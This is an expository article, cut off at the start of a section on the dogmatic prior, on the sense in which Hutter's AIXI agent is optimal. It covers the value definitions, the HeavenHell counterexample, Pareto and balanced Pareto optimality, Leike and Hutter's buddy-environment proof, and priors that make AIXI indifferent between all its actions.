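# In what sense is AIXI optimal? The claims, their refutations and what remains

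## AIXI and what it would mean for it to be optimal

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight. No computer can run AIXI, because this average is incomputable, but it serves as a theoretical ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls the AIXI framework "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence".

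AIXI is useful as a ceiling only if it is the best agent in some sense, and that sense has turned out to be surprisingly hard to specify. Hutter proved several optimality properties between 2000 and 2005 and expected stronger ones to follow. Then Laurent Orseau proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that one of Hutter's properties belongs to every policy and that another depends on an arbitrary choice inside AIXI's definition. They concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". Hutter co-wrote both this verdict and the 2026 one. The two are compatible only because "optimal" can mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some formal definitions.

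### Agents, environments and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do from numbers that score how well it is doing. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a household robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a signal from its owner. The observation and reward together make up the *percept* $e_t$. The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$.

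A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. In Hutter's setting, both rules may depend on the entire past. Researchers usually study Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and they often also assume that the agent can always return to any earlier situation. Hutter assumed neither. An environment can be a slot machine, a chess opponent who studies the agent's habits, or a world in which one wrong action ruins everything after it.

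How good is a policy in a given environment? Adding up its rewards forever may give an infinite total. Hutter's early definition therefore stops the sum at a fixed lifespan of $m$ steps, which is awkward for an agent whose behaviour in the long run is the whole point. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, got rid of the lifespan with a *discount function*: a weight $\gamma_k$ for the reward at each step $k$, with all the weights adding up to a finite number. The *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then the expected weighted average of future rewards:

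$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The expectation is over everything that could happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ from the history $h_{<t}$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total weight of the steps still to come, keeps the value between 0 (a reward of 0 at every step) and 1 (a reward of 1 at every step). The *optimal value* $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy reaches in $\nu$. Some policy reaches it because the theory assumes finitely many actions and percepts.

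The most common choice of weights is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step has value $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so a policy that earns a steady 0.4 from the start has a higher value.

Any discount function makes an agent somewhat short-sighted, and the *effective horizon* measures by how much. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of steps that carries all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted weight. Whatever happens beyond it can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon is the first $H$ with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 459 steps, regardless of the agent's age. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, the horizon instead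 grows in proportion to the agent's age, and at step $t$ it is roughly $99t$ steps for the same $\varepsilon$. This difference matters because some of the positive results about Bayesian agents hold only when the horizon grows.

### From one environment to all of them

An agent that knew the true environment, $\mu$, would face a planning problem and nothing more. It could work out the best policy before taking a single action. AIXI does not know $\mu$. The Bayesian way round this is to fix an *environment class* $\mathcal{M}$, a finite or countable set of environments that contains the true one, and to give each member $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$. These weights are the *prior*. The *Bayes mixture* $\xi$ is the average of all the environments under the prior:

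$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_{1:t}$ if the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior into *posterior weights*:

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. Suppose the class holds two environments with weight 1/2 each, and pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The mixture gives the first pull a 0.6 chance of producing the reward. If it does, the first environment's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75.

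One fact about the mixture does most of the work in the optimality proofs. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Before any history, the weights are the prior. Hutter calls it obvious that value is linear in the weights, and the proof is short. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any history under the mixture is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the separate environments. An expected reward is a sum of rewards times probabilities, so the expected reward in the mixture is the same weighted sum of the expected rewards in those environments. In the lever example, always pulling has value 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in the other, so its value in the mixture is 0.6, rising to 0.75 after one payout.

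A *Bayes-optimal policy* is a policy with the highest value in the mixture. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for one very large class, that of all computable environments, and for a *universal prior*, which gives every one of them some weight. The standard choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. This is Occam's razor with numbers attached, and it comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction in the 1960s. (Usage varies a little. Kim and Lee, for instance, apply the name AIXI to the Bayes-optimal policy for any countable class.)

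A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The *reference machine* is the universal Turing machine used to measure program lengths, where a universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different reference machine changes which environments count as simple, and so changes the prior.

In 2003 Hutter thought this dependence was slight because of invariance theorems. By these theorems, changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity, and the number of errors in Solomonoff's prediction, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem is possible for AIXI.

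In the original version with a lifespan of $m$ steps, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out in full, the whole agent fits in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program $q$ that reproduces all the percepts so far and then produces one particular possible future, and it weights each program by its length $\ell(q)$. The bracket before it is the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from step $m$, averaging over what the environment might return and picking the best action at each step. If two actions tie, AIXI may take either.

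Hutter's class is slightly wider than the computable environments, since it includes any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Some of these environments stop returning percepts at some point, and the value assigned to such a stop is a choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses interpreting the stop as the agent's death or as ignorance of what comes next.

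### What AIXI learns, and what it never finds out

AIXI is very good at prediction, in one respect. For any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, so long as $\pi$ is the policy that actually generates the history. This is *on-policy value convergence*. Applied to AIXI, it means that the agent's estimate of its own future reward becomes correct.

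The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, so it assigns every event at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. Any event with positive true probability therefore has positive probability in the mixture. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that, as the history grows, the mixture and the true environment come to agree on the probabilities of everything that may follow. Values are averages of numbers between 0 and 1 under those probabilities, so the values come to agree as well.

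But the theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1/2 at every pull. In one possible environment, the right lever gives 1 at every pull. In the other, it drops the agent into a *trap*, a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave and where reward stays low, here at 0. Let the prior give the trap environment weight 0.9. By linearity, trying the right lever has value 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying with the left. Waiting does not help, because the left lever returns the same percepts in both environments, so the weights never change. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the left lever forever. If there is no trap, it misses half the available reward at every step, even though it always predicts its own reward exactly.

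Given its prior, the agent has made no mistake. Most people who put a probability of 0.9 on disaster would leave the right lever alone too. AIXI does explore in other cases. Genewein and colleagues point out that exploration follows from its definition, since an action that is likely to reveal something useful has higher expected reward for that reason, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. The lever example is more troubling because it shows that the agent can also stop while it is still quite unsure which environment it is in, if it finds that exploring is not worth the risk.

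Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's actions will converge to those of an agent that knows the true environment only if the mixture becomes accurate for alternative actions as well as for those AIXI takes. He called environments "uniform" if accuracy for the actions taken leads to accuracy for the alternatives, and conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

### Heaven and hell

No agent, including AIXI, can be optimal in the strongest sense, which would mean doing as well in every environment as a policy built for that environment, or nearly as well once it has had time to learn. The counterexample is a pair of tiny environments that Hutter called HeavenHell.

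The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only its first choice affects its rewards. In environment $\mu_0$, it receives reward 1 forever if it starts with action 0 and reward 0 forever if it starts with action 1. Environment $\mu_1$ swaps these rewards.

| First action | Value in $\mu_0$ | Value in $\mu_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1, by a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent that knows which environment it is in gets value 1. Without that knowledge, it must commit before it has seen anything, and whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the other. The first reward reveals the true environment, but too late for the agent to benefit. More time or computing power does not help. Both environments are computable (by very short programs), so both belong to AIXI's class.

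With weight 0.6 on $\mu_0$ and 0.4 on $\mu_1$, the Bayes-optimal policy takes action 0 and has value 0.6 in the mixture. An agent that knew the true environment beforehand would have value 1 in either one. The difference of 0.4 comes from not knowing the environment, and no policy can eliminate it without that knowledge. Any workable notion of optimality must therefore require less than achieving the best value in every environment.

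Another of Hutter's examples shows an obstacle that remains even without traps. Suppose the agent has 65,536 possible actions, exactly one of which earns reward 1 each time, while all the others earn 0. No action has irreversible effects, but the agent can only try the actions one after another. For any order of trying, there is an environment in which the right action comes last, after 65,535 failures. That environment is simple, since specifying the right action takes about 16 bits.

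On a computable sequence of zeros and ones, Solomonoff's predictor makes a number of errors that is at most a small multiple of the sequence's complexity in bits. For an acting agent, the best general bound of this kind is of the order of 2 to the power of the complexity, which is too large to be useful in practice. Hutter defends this bound by arguing that no unbiased agent could do better. That seems right, but it also means the strongest argument for universal prediction does not carry over to action.

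### "Universally optimal"

Hutter wrote, in a numbered claim, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and described this as the main claim of the 2003 text. By his definition, a model is *universal* if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. It is *universally optimal* if, in addition, no program can solve or learn in significantly fewer interaction cycles.

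Hutter argued for this partly by analogy with pure prediction. The mixture converges to the true environment along the agent's history, and an agent that knows the true environment is optimal. In prediction, these two facts had been enough. He acknowledged that "significantly faster" had no precise meaning yet, writing that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". In his survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), published two years after Orseau's first negative result, he listed the properties he had proved and still wrote that AIXI is likely to be optimal in stronger senses.

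Four notions have since carried most of the debate.

- *Pareto optimality*: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one.
- *Balanced Pareto optimality*: no other policy has a higher prior-weighted sum of values over the class. By linearity that sum is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI has this property by definition. It is also what Genewein and colleagues give as the "precise sense" in which AIXI is optimal.
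- *Self-optimizing*: the policy's value converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class, whatever the earlier history. The two HeavenHell environments are enough to make a class too hard for an agent that starts with no history.
- *Asymptotic optimality*: the policy's value converges to the best possible value along the history that the policy itself produces. A fatal first step in HeavenHell then counts as a single error, because afterwards nothing better is available. Hutter thought this fairer to the agent, and claimed it for AIXI in every problem "of relevance". It comes in a strong form and in weaker ones that average the gap over time or over chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) records the strong form as a former conjecture about AIXI that fails in general.

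## Pareto optimality: true of AIXI and of every other policy

In any environment, some other policy does better than AIXI, if only because someone built it for that environment. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers supply it with maps and rules about cyclists that AIXI would have to learn by driving. The car's software would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Since nobody knows the true environment in advance, Hutter asked in 2002 whether a single policy could match the Bayes-optimal one in every environment and beat it in at least one. He proved that no policy can, which makes the Bayes-optimal policy *Pareto optimal*, a term from economics.

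To define it exactly, say that a policy $\tilde\pi$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu} \ge V^{\pi}_{\nu}\ \text{ for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\tilde\pi}_{\rho} > V^{\pi}_{\rho}\ \text{ for at least one } \rho\in\mathcal{M},$$

where all values are values at the start, before any history. A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if no policy dominates it. The definition involves no prior, and it ignores the size of the gains and losses. A policy that is far better in a million environments and slightly worse in one does not dominate.

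Pareto optimality can fail to exclude any policy. In the HeavenHell pair, any gain in one environment is a loss in the other, so no policy dominates another and all are Pareto optimal in that class.

### Hutter's proof

The proof is by contradiction and takes one line. Let $\pi_\xi$ be a Bayes-optimal policy, and suppose that some $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. Multiply the value in each environment by that environment's weight and add everything up:

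$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu} \;>\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi_\xi}_{\xi}.$$

Both equalities hold because value is linear in the mixture. The inequality holds because every term on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right, and one is larger. So $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi_\xi$. This is impossible because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value there by definition.

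The proof needs positive weights to make the inequality strict. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ beats $\pi_\xi$ only in environment $\rho$. If $w_\rho$ were zero, the advantage would vanish from the sum, and the two sides could be equal. For example, suppose two levers give the same reward in environment A, while in environment B the left lever gives 0 and the right one gives 1. An agent with all its weight on A is indifferent between the levers and may pull the left one forever, although always pulling the right one dominates that policy. Any positive weight on B, however small, makes the agent prefer the right lever.

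The argument makes no other assumptions about the environments. They may contain traps, and the agent need not learn anything. The weights can be any positive numbers with a finite sum. The theorem is therefore no help in choosing a prior, since a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal whether its prior is sensible or terrible.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal starting from any later history. The proof is the same, except that posterior weights replace the prior weights. A posterior weight is zero only if the environment gave the observed history probability zero. Policies have no defined value in such an environment after that history, so the comparison excludes the environment.

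The agent discussed earlier pulls a lever worth 1/2 forever because it believes the other lever may lead to a trap. The theorem implies that this agent is Pareto optimal at every step, however much reward it misses. Always pulling the other lever is better if there is no trap and worse if there is one, so neither policy dominates the other.

A similar result holds for sequence prediction, where the predictor's guesses do not affect what comes next. Hutter proved in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003) that no predictor dominates the one based on the Bayes mixture when the score is the expected number of errors or any other expected loss. He proved the same for squared distance and relative entropy, two measures of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The result fails for absolute distance, because the mixture's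 prediction is a weighted mean of the candidates' predictions, and a mean minimises squared distances but generally not absolute ones. Hutter said the result emphasised "the distinctiveness of Bayes-mixture strategies".

### Why every policy has the property

Twelve years later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. This includes the policy of doing nothing and even the policy that minimises expected reward in AIXI's own mixture. Hutter's earlier theorem is still correct, but in this class it holds because no policy dominates any other.

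The proof constructs what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments", which reward a given policy and punish its rivals. Take any policy $\pi$ and suppose that a rival $\tilde\pi$ dominates it.

1. The rival has a strictly higher value in some environment, so the two policies cannot always act alike. Find the first history $h'$ that both policies can produce and after which they take different actions, at a step that still carries some discounted weight. Call this step $k$. (If the policies parted only after all the weight was used up, their values would be equal everywhere.)
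2. Build an environment $\mu$ that returns the percepts of $h'$ during the first $k-1$ steps, whatever the agent does.
3. At step $k$, let everything depend on the action. If it is the action that $\pi$ takes after $h'$, then $\mu$ returns reward 1 forever. After any other action, it returns reward 0 forever.

Both policies collect the same rewards before step $k$. From then on, $\pi$ gets the highest possible reward at every step and $\tilde\pi$ gets nothing, so

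$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0 .$$

The rival policy $\tilde\pi$ is therefore worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is computable, it belongs to the class, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$. If the policies differ at the first step, $\mu$ is one of the HeavenHell environments. Otherwise, it is a HeavenHell environment preceded by a fixed opening sequence.

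For example, suppose discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the two policies first differ at step 3, after rewards of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Steps | Share of the discounted weight | Reward for $\pi$ | Reward for $\tilde\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 and after | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Value in $\mu$ | | 0.884 | 0.074 |

The first two rewards cancel out, so the gap is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A later split gives a smaller gap, and at step 100 it is $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. But Pareto optimality does not depend on the size of the gap, so a loss of 0.00003 in one contrived environment prevents the rival from dominating, even if the rival is far better in all the others.

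The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is incomputable, as AIXI is, because a program can reward the action $\pi$ would take without running $\pi$. The program contains a finite list of percepts and one action, and it compares the agent's action at step $k$ with the stored one. There are only finitely many actions, so one could write a program for each, and one of these programs contains the action $\pi$ takes at step $k$. It may be impossible to tell which program that is, but the theorem requires only that it exists.

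Leike and Hutter's proof covers deterministic policies, and Leike later extended the theorem to random ones. For random policies, we can take the first history after which the two policies give some action different probabilities, and an action that $\pi$ then takes more often than $\tilde\pi$ does. The environment replays the percepts as before, and gives reward 1 forever only if the agent's earlier actions match the history and it now takes the chosen action. Since the policies agree up to that point, they reach the history with the same probability. The gap in value is the difference between the two action probabilities, times the probability of reaching the history, times $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$. If $\pi$ takes the action with probability 0.6 and $\tilde\pi$ with probability 0.5, and both reach the history a quarter of the time, a split at step 3 gives a gap of 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.81, or about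 0.02.

A similar construction works against the 2003 result on prediction, at least when the score is the number of errors up to a fixed step $n$. Take two deterministic predictors and a shortest string after which their guesses differ. Let a sequence start with this string, follow one predictor's guesses up to step $n$, and then be all zeros. The sequence is computable because only finitely many symbols precede the zeros. Both predictors make the same errors on the initial string. After it, the favoured predictor makes no errors up to step $n$, and the other makes at least one. Every deterministic predictor is therefore Pareto optimal by this score in the class of all computable sequences, so the property does not distinguish Bayes mixtures.

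### What a narrow class changes

Pareto optimality is trivial here because the class of environments is so large. In a small class, it can exclude many policies. Suppose an agent has three levers and only two environments are possible. In environment A, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.9 and the right lever 0.1. In environment B, these rewards are swapped. The middle lever gives 0.3 in both. A single pull of the left or right lever reveals which environment the agent is in. With $\gamma = 0.9$ again, the values are as follows.

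| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left once, then the better lever | 0.90 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Right once, then the better lever | 0.82 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Always left | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |
| Always right | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Always middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

Pareto optimality gives sensible results here. It excludes the policy that settles for the middle lever and the two policies that never react to what they see. With equal weights on A and B, a Bayes-optimal policy is one of the two that learn, and its value in the mixture is 0.86.

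Always pulling the middle lever does not become Pareto optimal if we add an environment $C_1$ that gives a reward of 1 forever if the first pull is on the middle lever and 0 forever otherwise. The two learning policies get nothing in $C_1$, so they no longer dominate always pulling the middle lever, but a slightly more careful policy does. It pulls the middle lever once, and if the reward is 0.3, which rules out $C_1$, it tries the left lever and then stays with whichever lever is better. Its values in A, B and $C_1$ are 0.84, 0.77 and 1, compared with 0.3, 0.3 and 1 for always pulling the middle lever.

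To stop this policy from dominating, the class needs an environment $C_2$ that looks just like A and B at first. It gives a reward of 0.3 for the first pull, and later rewards then depend on whether the agent pulls the middle lever again. The buddy environments have to replay the history up to the split because a rival policy could otherwise recognise them and choose the actions they reward. A rival that waits for two pulls before exploring requires another environment, $C_3$, and so on. Once the class contains all of these environments, always pulling the middle lever is Pareto optimal.

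These additions are very simple. Leike and Hutter point out that the environment in their proof is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, which has a finite number of internal states that the agent does not see directly. For a split at step 3, five states are enough: three to count the steps, one for heaven and one for hell. Pareto optimality is therefore trivial even in the class of all such finite-state environments, which is much smaller than AIXI's.

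The buddy environments all contain a heaven and a hell that the agent can never leave, but Pareto optimality can also be a weak requirement in classes without traps. One example is the class of all two-lever slot machines in which each lever pays 1 with some fixed rational probability, and otherwise 0. Always pulling the left lever is Pareto optimal in this class. Any policy with a higher value on some machine must try the right lever after some finite run of wins and losses on the left. On the machine whose left lever pays half the time and whose right lever never pays, every such run has positive probability. The policy will therefore sometimes try the right lever there and give up expected reward, so its value on that machine is lower than that of always pulling left. Pareto optimality in this class thus permits an agent that never tries its second option, which is a clear failure to learn.

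### A necessary condition that excludes nothing

Hutter never presented Pareto optimality as sufficient. In 2002 he called it a "necessary condition" for an agent that aims to be optimal, and he repeated the remark when he stated the theorem for AIXI. In the prediction paper he described it as "sort of a minimal demand", and wrote that a scheme without it "cannot be regarded as optimal in any reasonable sense". He also remarks there that every algorithm for search and optimisation is Pareto optimal, which is close to the later negative result. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, by which all search algorithms perform equally well on a uniform average over all problems, because an algorithm that was never worse than another and sometimes better would have a higher average.

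Pareto optimality is closely related to the statistical notion of *admissibility*, which Hutter mentions. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator is at least as accurate for every possible true value and more accurate for some. Statisticians have long known that this is a weak requirement. An estimator that ignores the data and always guesses 3 is usually admissible, because no other estimator is as accurate when the true value is 3. That true value plays the same role for the estimator as a buddy environment does for a policy.

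It was fair to describe Pareto optimality as a minimal demand, but the description did not reveal that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. The condition therefore cannot help to choose between policies there. Others had claimed more for the theorem than Hutter's remarks justified. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a thesis written under Hutter, counted it among "the strongest known results" for a completely general agent, alongside the self-optimizing theorem. A later thesis under Hutter, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), listed Pareto optimality among the notions that are "too weak to be useful".

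*Quantum AIXI* (2025) still introduces AIXI as Pareto optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists the property among AIXI's "nice optimality results". Both statements are true, but for the class of all computable environments, Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

Pareto optimality is a weak criterion because any loss, even in a single environment, stops one policy from dominating another, and a large class always contains an environment in which the better policy loses. Hutter wrote in 2002 that a significant gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few others. To allow for such trade-offs, he proposed *balanced* Pareto optimality in the same paper, which sums gains and losses weighted by the prior.

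## Balanced Pareto optimality: a guarantee relative to the prior

Suppose an agent has to choose between two levers, and its first pull commits it to that lever forever. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. The right lever gives 0.4 in one environment and 0.8 in another. Neither choice dominates the other, so Pareto optimality doesn't rank them, but we can rank them by weighting the environments with a prior. If the first environment has weight 0.8 and the second 0.2, choosing right over left loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the first and gains only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the second, so the left lever is better.

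Balanced Pareto optimality, which Hutter introduced in 2002, extends this accounting to the whole class. A policy $\pi$ has the property if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\left(V^{\pi}_{\nu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right) \ge 0 .$$

Hutter proved that every Bayes-optimal policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal. Value is linear in the mixture, so the prior-weighted sum of the value differences between $\pi$ and any other policy $\tilde\pi$ equals $V^{\pi}_{\xi} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\xi}$. This difference cannot be negative, because $\pi$ has the highest value in the mixture.

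The theorem limits what a rival can gain. Suppose the rival does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in only one environment, $\lambda$. Then in any other environment $\eta$,

$$\text{gain in } \eta \;\le\; \frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta}\times \text{loss in } \lambda .$$

A rival policy that loses 0.1 in an environment of weight 0.8 can gain at most 0.4 in one of weight 0.2. In the lever example, the right lever could therefore give a reward of up to 0.9 in the second environment and the left lever would still be Bayes-optimal. In the other direction, a loss of 0.1 at weight 0.2 allows a gain of at most 0.025 at weight 0.8. A rival that loses in no environment cannot gain in any, so a balanced Pareto optimal policy is also Pareto optimal.

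Under the standard universal prior, the ratio doubles with every bit by which $\eta$ is more complex than $\lambda$. If $\eta$ is 10 bits simpler, a loss of 0.1 in $\lambda$ allows a gain of at most about 0.0001 in $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 10 bits more complex, the limit on the gain is 102, which has no effect because no value exceeds 1. AIXI's guarantee therefore weakens as environments get more complex, and how complex an environment is depends on the reference machine.

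For any given prior, balanced Pareto optimality is a real restriction on policies. For example, buddy environments that punish exploration make the policy of always pulling the middle of three levers, for a reward of 0.3, Pareto optimal. They cannot make it balanced Pareto optimal, however much weight they have. Each reward of 0.3 rules out another buddy environment, and the total weight of those that remain shrinks towards zero, while the two ordinary environments keep their weight. A rival policy that waits long enough before trying the left lever gains more in the ordinary environments than it loses in the remaining buddy environments. Always pulling the middle lever would be balanced Pareto optimal only if the prior gave a large weight to an environment that punishes exploration and that the agent can never rule out by pulling that lever.

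### Bayes optimality and the Legg–Hutter score

Hutter's proof also works in reverse. If the sum is at least zero for every rival, no rival has a higher value in the mixture, so the policy is Bayes-optimal. Balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality are therefore the same property, and AIXI has it by definition.

The same quantity also serves as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to turn an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. They had arrived at that idea, as Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, recount, after surveying some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. The score of a policy is the sum of its values in all environments, weighted by the prior:

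$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi} .$$

The second equality again follows from linearity. Legg and Hutter used the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and, instead of discounting, allowed only environments whose total reward is at most 1. The version with discounted values is Leike and Hutter's. A policy has the highest possible score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI scores highest when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Legg and Hutter remark that this is no coincidence, because they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that mirrored AIXI's equations.

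In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still described AIXI as, "by definition", the upper bound of this measure. That is correct, but AIXI's top score is not evidence in its favor, because it follows from the definition. The evidence has to come from reasons to think the measure captures intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give some examples of rankings that seem right. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than both, and it improves further if it looks further back or plans further ahead.

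The weights are harder to justify. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor and point out that intelligence tests also rely on it. The answer counted as correct after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports scoring agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

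No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The policy that minimises expected reward has the lowest score. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the highest or lowest achievable score by storing the right actions for the early steps in a table. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that copies AIXI for 459 steps and then repeats one action forever scores within 0.01 of the maximum. The table would be impossibly large, but an agent can evidently score close to the maximum without acting sensibly for its whole life.

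### The freedom in a universal prior

A prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. This requirement is very weak. For example, if we shrink all the weights of the standard universal prior to 1% of their size and give the other 99% to any one environment in the class, the result is still a universal prior.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows how to build a machine with this kind of bias, using strings in place of environments. On the input 0, the machine prints a fixed string of a million random bits. On any input that begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest. Given random input, the ordinary machine prints that string with probability roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The biased machine prints it more than half the time, yet it can run every program of the ordinary machine with only one extra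 bit of input.

Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave. The *indifference prior* is for an AIXI with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine that defines this prior reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask, one bit for each step. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

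All masks are equally long, so they have equal weight. For every environment in which action 0 earns a reward at step 5, there is an equally weighted copy in which action 1 earns it. The agent also cannot learn from experience which action is better, because the mask has a separate bit for each step, so knowing about a swap at step 5 does not help predict one at step 6. The probabilities of the percepts are therefore independent of the actions, and every policy has the same value in the mixture. All policies are then Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

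This machine is strange because all its programs are more than $m$ bits long and it has to match the agent's lifetime. If AIXI lives longer than $m$ steps on the same machine, the proof fails.

### The dogmatic prior

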